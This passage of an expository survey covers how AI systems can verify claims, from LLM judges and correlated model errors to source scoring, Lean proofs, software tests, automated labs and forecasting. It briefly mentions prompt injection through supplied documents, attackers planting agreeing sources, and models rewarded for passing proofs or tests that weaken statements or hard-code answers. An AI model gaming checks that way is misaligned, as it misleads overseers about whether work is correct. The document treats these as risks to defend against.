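No prompt that Lee and colleagues tried on GPT-4o solved the problem. Telling the judge to rely only on the reference reduced the loss of accuracy on science questions with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while worked examples made no real difference. Step-by-step reasoning helped more when the replacements were plausible, cutting the loss on questions about recent and changing facts from 8.4 to 2.1 points. This is encouraging because real updates are usually plausible. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the reference contradicts what they have already learned, but they did not test this.

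A model's beliefs can also affect the search. Some systems ask a model to write an imaginary document about the claim and then search for real documents that resemble it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) found that Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write a supporting document for a claim it believed false. About half of the retrieved evidence changed depending on whether the imaginary document supported the claim, opposed it or was neutral, but the final verdicts were fairly stable.

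The judge may rely on memory when the evidence is missing. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a training method, REAL, that reduces this tendency, though less so for claims about climate.

### Would a stronger judge solve this?

These failings may be limited to weak or old models, and a stronger judge might make good use of whatever evidence exists. Lee and colleagues' results partly support this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points of accuracy on any of their question sets, and only 0.3 on recent and changing facts with plausible replacements. But some larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones in the same family.

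In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told six models to answer only from a given passage. The newer GPT-5.2 still did about 31 points worse when the passage implausibly contradicted its beliefs than when it agreed with them, the largest gap of the six. But the researchers made the contradicting passages absurd on purpose (one recommended motor oil for toothache), and a fact-checker should perhaps resist such a source.

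The opposite test gave more worrying results. GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, but 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Training a judge to defer more to documents could make this worse. Sun, Bai and Dredze warn that blindly following a supplied text also increases the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document.

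Better judges would probably avoid mistakes like the one about Labor Day. But if a system accepts only supported claims, its coverage cannot exceed $e$, no matter how good the judge is. Given the newspaper article and the town directory, a perfect judge would answer "not enough information" for the claims about the rye bread and the Monday closing, though the first is true and the second is false. If a website mistakenly listed the bakery as closed on Mondays, the same judge would correctly mark the false claim as supported.

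## When agreement among sources counts as evidence

If a second website also lists the bakery on Mill Street as closed on Mondays, the claim becomes more believable, unless that website copied its hours from the first. The two pages agree in either case, so a fact-checking system that only counts matching pages can't detect the copying.

### Three reports, or one report three times

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the value of each report. It is simplest in terms of odds. If $C$ is a claim and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are reports of it from sources that work independently, then

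$$\frac{P(C \mid r_1,\dots,r_m)}{P(\text{not } C \mid r_1,\dots,r_m)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{P(r_i \mid C)}{P(r_i \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

The last fraction is the report's likelihood ratio, the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a rumour says that a town's mayor has resigned, and one in ten such rumours turns out to be true, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Each local news site is four times as likely to carry the story if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and three independent reports raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%. But if the second and third sites republish everything the first one carries, they would repeat its story whether or not it was true, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 31%.

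In many real cases, sources are only partly independent. Suppose a site working alone would carry a story 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, but each later site has a 50% chance of copying the first site instead of working alone. Once the first site has run the story, each later site has a 90% chance of running it if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The ratio is only 1.5, compared with 4 for a site working alone.

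| Sites carrying the story | All independent | Later sites copy half the time | Later sites always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 94% | 31% |

### What the argument from agreement assumes

Treating agreement as strong evidence assumes that sources reach their claims independently, are more likely to make a claim when it is true, and make different errors when they are wrong. An attacker who plants matching sources, as Metales and Grabenheinrich did, breaks all three assumptions, but each can also fail without any intent to deceive.

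Sources are not independent if they share an origin. Two articles can have no sentence in common and still come from one press release, so deleting duplicate text removes only the obvious copies. Language models make shared origins harder to spot. If two shop directories get the bakery's hours from the same chatbot, both may list the same wrong guess in different words. When that chatbot later checks the claim, it finds two pages that agree with its memory because both repeat its mistake. Models may also give such pages too much weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models prefer text written by language models when documents conflict.

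Sources that are usually right can all be wrong after a fact changes. Older pages, for example, still name Alex Chriss as the head of PayPal. Ignoring pages written before 1 March 2026 would help, but a system needs some sign that the fact has changed before it can choose that date.

Agreement is most convincing when there are many ways to be wrong. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, built this idea into a Google system for scoring websites. In their model, a source gives the right answer with probability $A$ and otherwise picks one of $n$ wrong answers, all equally likely. A report then favours the answer it gives over any single alternative by a ratio of

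$$\frac{nA}{1-A}.$$

If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, a source that is right 80% of the time is 40 times as likely to give a particular answer when it is true as when it is false. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio is only 4, because everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. Wrong answers can also cluster when there are many to choose from. People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, so a thousand of them agreeing is little evidence that Sydney is right.

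### Scoring sources without an answer key

Reliable sources should count for more than unreliable ones, but measuring reliability seems to require the ground truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody has the patient's true response. Their method estimates the observers' error rates and the true responses together. Dong and colleagues describe a similar procedure for websites:

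1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. For each question, use these accuracies to calculate how probable each answer is.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

A website that agrees with others on widely covered questions gets a high score, so its claims carry more weight on questions that few sites cover.

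Google's full system used sixteen programs to extract simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the system estimated separately whether a page stated a fact and whether the fact was true. It processed 2.8 billion extracted facts from more than 2 billion pages and had enough data to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

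Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 websites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because the extracted facts were trivial, off-topic or misread, not because the sites had too many facts wrong. The scores also had little to do with popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of how heavily other pages link to a page, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

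The procedure can go wrong when most sources share a mistake. Suppose it has only five directories that list whether each shop on Mill Street opens on Mondays. Three were copied from an old list that is now wrong about every shop, and two were compiled by phoning the shops and are right about all of them. The procedure starts by assuming that each directory is 80% accurate. With three directories against two, the wrong answers have odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%, so the procedure rates the three copies as 80% accurate and the other two as 20% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right only 20% of the time is evidence for the opposite answer, so in the next round all five directories count in favour of the wrong answers and the odds rise to 1,024 to 1.

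The reports alone don't reveal the error, because they would look the same if the three directories had been right. Knowing the true hours of a few shops would help. Dong and colleagues found that their system ranked true facts above false ones much better when its starting scores came from Freebase, a database of known facts, though Freebase also supplied many of the test answers. They left open how to detect copying across billions of pages.

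### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer could also use language models as the sources, accepting a claim only if models from several companies approve it. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Mistakes coincided more often among more accurate models, even those from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, checking one against another may catch a smaller share of them.

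Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If $k$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the equivalent above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. Other ways of combining the votes, including Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges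 would have had.

The answers counted as correct in that test were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. But models also share errors on questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer without an answer key can't tell which one.

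Forecasts are closer to breaking news, because nobody has the answer when the model gives its own. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Repeated answers from a single model are also weak evidence. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time, as Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*

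For an acceptance decision, the important figure is how often two verifiers accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two false-acceptance rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. Two independent verifiers that each accept 5% of false claims would both accept only 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. That is still an improvement on one verifier, though requiring both to approve would also turn away more true claims.

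Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. On the worst set of claims, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little, if at all. With one type of probe that reads the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

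Their paper also offers a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both that the bakery is closed on Mondays and that it is open on Mondays, they share at least one error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It can't catch the rest, where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

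### Recording who passed a claim on

To tell copies from independent reports, a system needs each claim's provenance, a record of where it came from and who passed it on. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method that Muslim scholars developed for hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. After his death in 632, these reports passed from person to person, and some were mistaken or invented. Scholars attached the full chain of narrators to each report and graded every narrator for honesty and precision. In Raja's version, the narrators are websites, models, human contributors and the programs that collect text.

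A chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator, and a chain with a missing link counts as weak. Suppose a good newspaper prints a bakery's hours, a program copies the article, and a model condenses it into a note. If the model often confuses days of the week, the note gets the model's grade, not the newspaper's. A second chain that shares no narrators with the first can raise the grade if it is good enough itself. The system checks the content separately, and when a claim from a good chain contradicts what the system already holds, a person decides.

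Hadith scholars also watched for pivots, narrators through whom several apparently separate chains passed. A press release behind a dozen articles is a pivot, and so is a chatbot that supplied information to several directories. Raja's system looks for shared narrators, original sources and model families, but it can detect only recorded connections. Raja also notes that the system doesn't deal with two separate sources that repeat the same inherited mistake.

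Raja tested the grading on 20,000 statements from physics textbooks, after passing them through four simulated programs that corrupted between 1% and 18% of what they handled. The system had to grade the programs by auditing a sample. It graded three correctly but never graded the worst one, because that program appeared too rarely in the sample. It also rejected one program and held back every claim that had passed through it, 29% of the total. Most of those claims must have been intact, since the rejected program corrupted only 15% of its text.

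The system accepted no corrupted claims, but in the main comparison it accepted at most 4.8% of claims. The content-checking component returned "unverifiable" for most ordinary prose, so the test doesn't show whether grading narrators works better than simpler methods. Corroboration was also rare. When Raja compared two physics textbooks with different authors and publishers, only about 0.5% of the sentences had a match in the other book. New facts about small businesses will presumably have even fewer independent reports.

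### Whether models learn which sources to trust

A system might need less of this record-keeping if models learned in training which sources to believe. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on statements of who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement carried one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that didn't.

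The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. The model's later answers relied more on the statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size, becoming noticeable at about 1 billion weights. For reasons that remain unexplained, when the researchers asked directly who an alias was, the model did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag.

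In that experiment, the questions and answers served as an answer key. Without one, a model can learn only which sources agree with the rest of its training data. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on invented biographies that contradicted each other. The model favoured the newspaper-style version over the novel-style one 64% of the time. The researchers then added other texts that supported one side. When these texts backed the novel-style version nine times out of ten, the model's preference reversed, even for people the added texts did not cover. Its preference therefore followed the majority, as the scores of the Mill Street directories did.

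Slocum and colleagues found that citing famous institutions did not help to implant a claim, but their documents all supported the same claim. Li and colleagues made the model choose between conflicting versions, so the two findings may be compatible.

Developers can show a model where each training document came from by putting the document's web address at the top. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that a model trained this way may learn to prioritise useful sources. But labels giving only the topic worked about as well, so the benefit may come from grouping similar documents rather than from learning which sources to trust.

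When documents in a prompt conflict, models prefer some sources to others. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, every model favoured it over the government's, although the repeated table added no evidence. When they showed the table once and attributed it to two different users, the models still favoured the government. The models responded to repeated text and largely ignored the number of sources, which is the opposite of what they should do under Bayes' rule.

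Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Giving a small Gemma model extra training and a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so newer reasoning models may do better. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that reasoning models were better at favouring reliable sources, though none did so consistently. A system could also delete exact duplicates before the model reads them, but it would still need to know where each text came from to recognise a reworded copy.

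## Claims that a proof, a program or an experiment can settle

A short program can check that 104,729 is the 10,000th prime number by listing the primes and counting them. For claims like this, the verdict doesn't depend on who first made the claim, how many websites copied it, or what a source, a judge model or the model in training thinks of it. Someone still has to put the claim into a form that a machine can check, and then say what the result means. These steps involve little interpretation for a formal proof, more for a software test, and the most for a laboratory experiment.

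### How a machine checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Lean is one of the most widely used. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers, $m$ and $n$, is even. A proof might go like this:

1. By the definition of "even", there are whole numbers $j$ and $k$ with $m = 2j$ and $n = 2k$.
2. Therefore $m + n = 2j + 2k$.
3. By the distributive law, which Lean's library already contains, $2j + 2k = 2(j + k)$.
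4. So $m + n$ is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

People usually write such a proof as a series of commands called tactics, which change what remains to be proved until nothing remains. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how Lean then expands the tactics into a complete formal object, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks. Every step has to follow by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. If step 3 said $2jk$ instead of $2(j + k)$, no rule would produce it and the kernel would reject the proof, even if the rest looked sensible.

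Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs are an excellent task for language models because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they invent. The checker also makes repeated attempts useful. Unlike a vote among models, it needs only one valid proof, which it can identify among a hundred failures.

A model can train on these verdicts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses the simplest reward for a statement $x$ and an attempted proof $y$:

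$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ proves } x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model writes several attempts at a proof, Lean checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Training on majority votes works similarly, but a wrong majority produces wrong rewards. Lean can also return error messages, and *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) let a model with 7 billion weights read them and correct itself during training. This improved two existing provers by 3.2% and 2.0% on a standard set of problems, with 128 attempts allowed per problem.

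A failed search for a proof is only weak evidence against the claim, just like a failed search for documents. The model may not be good enough to find one. To reject the claim, the system needs a proof that the claim is false.

The method now works on a very large scale. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set Claude to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic explains that they succeeded after moving to a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which. The finished proof rests on 29,511 theorems. Anthropic had them all rechecked and also ran the proof through a second, independently written kernel, in case the first had a bug. A sceptic needs to read only the statement of the final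 theorem and the definitions it uses.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is short, and Lean's library already had an agreed formal statement of it. Most claims are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into Lean. If the translation is wrong, the kernel can correctly verify a proof of the wrong statement.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set (a closed interval, for example) reaches a maximum. In the faithful version, there is one point $x$ where the function is at least as high as at every other point $y$. The second version swaps the order, so that for every $y$ there is some $x$ where the function is at least as high as at $y$, which is trivially true because $x$ can be $y$ itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and later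 work could then cite a trivial result as a deep theorem. The third version omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. This makes the statement false, so no proof of it can get past Lean's kernel.

A translation can also make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a deliberately wrong piece of arithmetic: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. A model that specialises in translating mathematics into Lean translated the claim correctly except that it made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, because $3^1$ is 3 and $3^2$ is 9. The formal statement therefore begins with an impossible assumption, from which any conclusion follows logically, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51 or any other number.

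*FaithformBench* (2026) took correct steps of mathematical reasoning, altered them to make them wrong, and gave both kinds to eight systems that translate them into formal statements. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be a false formal statement. Among the four models trained specially for translation, those that were better at translating correct steps were also more likely to turn wrong ones into something provable. If a verifier relies on such a translator, it can approve the corrected statement while the model learns the original, wrong claim.

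If a translation compiles, Lean has accepted it as well formed, but this is only weak evidence that it is right. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. If all the faithful ones compiled, about a third of those that compiled differed in meaning from the original. Human-made collections also contain unfaithful translations. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that audits of existing test sets found statements with missing or added assumptions.

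One remedy is to keep the statements apart from the proofs. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template for Lean projects in which one directory contains only the theorem statements. Two tools then confirm that the finished proofs prove exactly those statements. A person still has to read the directory, but it is far shorter than the proofs, and the model can't change it without being noticed.

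### What software tests leave out

Running a program can settle a claim about a single calculation, like the one about the 10,000th prime. Claims about how a program behaves on every possible input are harder to settle. Suppose a web page offers a leap-year function that returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The function is correct for 1999, 2000, 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong for some century years, which are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. It returns "yes" for 1900 and 2100, and neither is a leap year. Testing every year from 1901 to 2099 would not reveal the mistake.

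If a program fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of its inputs, the probability that it passes $m$ tests chosen at random is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The leap-year function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it passes 100 random tests 47% of the time. A program that fails on one input in a million passes 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. A failure rate that low may be good enough for a calendar, but not for software under attack, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

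Developers can run many more tests by fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. A proof can cover every input. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), some of the bugs Claude found had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software, so they had already been tested extensively.

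The project reduced the translation problem by reusing existing fuzzing tests. Software turned each test into a formal statement, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the test program crash with a memory error (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The proofs are for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and average about 600,000 lines per compiled program. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

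However, the proved property covers only test programs that do one thing at a time on one type of chip, and a library that gave wrong answers without crashing would still satisfy it. Proving that a program works correctly requires a specification of what it should do. Zlib, a widely used compression format, has a published specification, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation follows it.

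Most software has no precise written specification, and a model that writes one itself may get it wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but around 46% on agreement with the real program. In another study they cite, specifications written by language models accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and models used as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

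Training can make the gaps worse. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a model rewarded whenever a proof or test passes has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Similarly, a model that has seen the four leap-year tests could pass them with a program that just lists four answers, so a developer who trains on passing programs should keep some tests hidden.

### Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses

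Finding out which gene in yeast makes a particular enzyme requires growing yeast, because proof and computation can't show it. Researchers including a group at Aberystwyth University automated the whole process in a robot scientist called Adam, which they described in 2009 in *The Automation of Science*. Adam worked on "orphan" enzymes, which must exist because yeast carries out the reactions they drive, but whose genes nobody had identified.

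- **Hypothesis.** Adam's software combined a logical model of yeast metabolism, covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, with databases of known genes. From these it proposed that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme.
- **Trial.** If the proposal is right, yeast without that gene should respond differently from normal yeast when it receives chemicals related to the enzyme's reaction. Adam took the modified strain from a freezer and grew it alongside normal yeast, with and without those chemicals.
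- **Measurement.** Over as many as five days, instruments recorded how cloudy each culture was, at least once every half hour. Cloudier liquid contains more yeast.
- **Update.** The software compared the growth curves and estimated how often a difference that clear would appear if the labels on the cultures were shuffled at random. If this was rare, the hypothesis gained support, and Adam went on to the next one.

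Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, using more than 6.6 million measurements. For 18 of the 20, a difference as clear as the observed one would have appeared by chance less than 5% of the time. Twelve of these were new findings. The researchers then found strong existing evidence in the literature for six of the 20 hypotheses, which Adam had treated as open because its database was incomplete. These six served as an accidental test with known answers. Five were among Adam's 18 successes, and the sixth missed the 5% threshold.

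One of the 18 was probably wrong, even though chance would have produced its result less than once in 10,000 times. Adam had proposed that a gene called BCY1 makes the enzyme glutaminase. Removing the gene changed how the yeast grew, but BCY1 was already known to regulate another protein, and that role could explain the change. The instruments had presumably measured the growth correctly, but a low probability of coincidence doesn't rule out another cause.

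The researchers therefore checked some results more directly. Adam had proposed three genes for an enzyme involved in making the amino acid lysine. The researchers purified the protein that each gene produces and found that all three proteins could drive the reaction.

### A-Lab and the compounds that may not have been new

In 2023 a laboratory in Berkeley, California, appeared to show that robots could do this far faster. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, which is designed to make solid compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, then grind and measure the product. If less than half of the product is the target compound, the software works out which intermediate reactions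 went wrong and proposes another recipe. According to Chemistry World (2024), the paper originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form regular layers that reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The software chose compounds that might be present, calculated the pattern they should produce, and adjusted the details until that pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This adjustment is called Rietveld refinement.

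Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed A-Lab's results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that it had made no new materials. They looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, two of them made with human help, and found problems in the analysis of 35.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
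|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurements very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit was not the one the calculations had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence separated the predicted compound from a known, disordered version | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known materials | 3 |

The commonest problem needs some explaining. In an ordered compound, each metal occupies its own positions in the crystal. In a disordered one, two metals share the same positions at random. The calculations behind A-Lab's targets covered only ordered compounds, and many of these were ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form. One target contained lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony differ by a single electron, and X-rays scatter from electrons, so the two versions have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurements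 with the known compound and some tin oxide. (It is a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.)

If the new compound and the known one would both produce the observed pattern, the measurement has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule, so it favours neither. A good fit is evidence for a new compound only if the known alternatives fit worse. Leeman and colleagues criticise A-Lab for looking only for confirmation.

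How a laboratory chooses its experiments affects whether it will notice such alternatives. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice of the next experiment $a$ as

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \Big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(y,a)] + \eta\, I(\omega; Y_a \mid D_t) - \lambda\,\text{Cost}(a) - \kappa\,\text{Risk}(a)\Big].$$

Here $U$ is how valuable the outcome $y$ would be, and $I$ is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about the true state $\omega$, given the data $D_t$ so far. The other symbols set the weights. A laboratory that puts most weight on $U$ keeps trying to make its target. A-Lab's loop, for example, was built to raise the yield. With more weight on $I$, a laboratory would also run a test that could distinguish the target from a disordered version of it, even though the test produces no material.

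Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. By January 2026, *Nature* had published a correction, *Author Correction*, in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36, which are not the same set as the 36 in the critique, and found that they could not settle the other four with X-rays alone. The corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

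The correction therefore withdraws the claim of discovery and defends most of the identifications. By the team's own count, the measurements could not fully support 10% of the automated identifications, though some of those four compounds may well have been present. If Leeman and colleagues are right, the claim of discovery, which made the headlines, was wrong for every compound. X-ray measurements could not have shown that a compound was new, because that depends on what other chemists have already made, which a system has to check against documents.

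### Automated laboratories since then

Recent systems give the language model less freedom over the measurements. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) reports results for 203 samples of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A fixed program measured how light passed through each sample and calculated a number related to disorder in the crystal. The program failed on 20 samples. For those, the agent could adjust certain settings within set limits or decline to answer. It recovered 16 values and declined to give the other four, so the share of samples without a value fell from 9.9% to 2.0%. These figures count missing values, not wrong ones, so they aren't directly comparable with A-Lab's 10%. But the option to decline would have helped with A-Lab's four inconclusive compounds.

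Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) gave an agent somewhat more to do in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Within limits that people had set, the agent chose and interpreted measurements, flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, which are chemicals that take electrons from others. Its ranking matched that of a conventional scripted analysis, and organic chemists confirmed its interpretations. This is a good result, but a single campaign is not enough to conclude that the agent makes no errors.

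A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, though people still have to verify and interpret the results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that such a laboratory certifies that a particular sample has a particular measured property, but not that the hypothesis behind the experiment holds for untested materials. Better instruments would not remove this more basic limit. A model that learns from an automated laboratory would do better to store "this sample, made this way, gave this reading" than the general law that the reading suggests.

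### Waiting for the event

Some claims can't be checked today but will be easy to check later. For example, a claim that a company will replace its chief executive by June can be checked in July. A model can assign the claim a probability now and be scored once the outcome is known.

The score has to reward honest probabilities. One common choice is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true probability $p$ and the model forecasts $q$, its average score is

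$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Exaggerating in either direction lowers the average. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on this score. For each event, the model makes four separate forecasts. After the outcome is known, training makes the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts more likely. Suppose the four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%:

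| Forecast | Score above or below average if it happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.54 | −1.14 |
| 70% | +0.29 | −0.04 |
| 60% | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| 20% | −0.96 | +0.94 |

If the true probability was 70%, the event still fails to happen three times in ten, and training then favours a forecast of 20% over one of 70%. A single outcome can't show whether 70% was a sensible forecast, so training needs many events for such chance results to average out.

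Training on predictions also requires prompt answers. At 20:00 each day, *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions that should have answers the next day, and the model makes its predictions. At 20:30 the following evening, *FutureWorld* looks up the outcomes and updates the model's weights. It discards any question whose answer it can't find. This is sensible, but it probably makes the training favour outcomes that official sources report quickly, such as market prices, over slow or disputed ones.

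Developers can save time by using events that are already over, as long as the model sees only what was available beforehand. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model could search the web, but filters removed anything published after each question's cutoff. Training improved the calibration of its probabilities by 30% to 40% and cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. On 265 test questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model from 2025. That difference is too small to mean much, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

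Betting sites cover a limited range of subjects, so *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates training questions from daily news. *AlphaBet* (2026) used a similar procedure to train a comparison model on 52,183 questions. One language model read each article and proposed three questions that the article answered, and another helped to select and validate them. The events don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the model usually learns of them from a document. For these questions, the recorded outcome is whatever the newspaper printed, so if the newspaper got a result wrong, training rewards the wrong forecast.

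Settled forecasts could also help score sources. When three of the five Mill Street directories shared the same mistakes, nothing in their listings showed which group was right. If each directory had also listed the shops' opening hours for the coming holiday, a few visits that day would have shown which directories to trust.

### Facts that leave nothing to test

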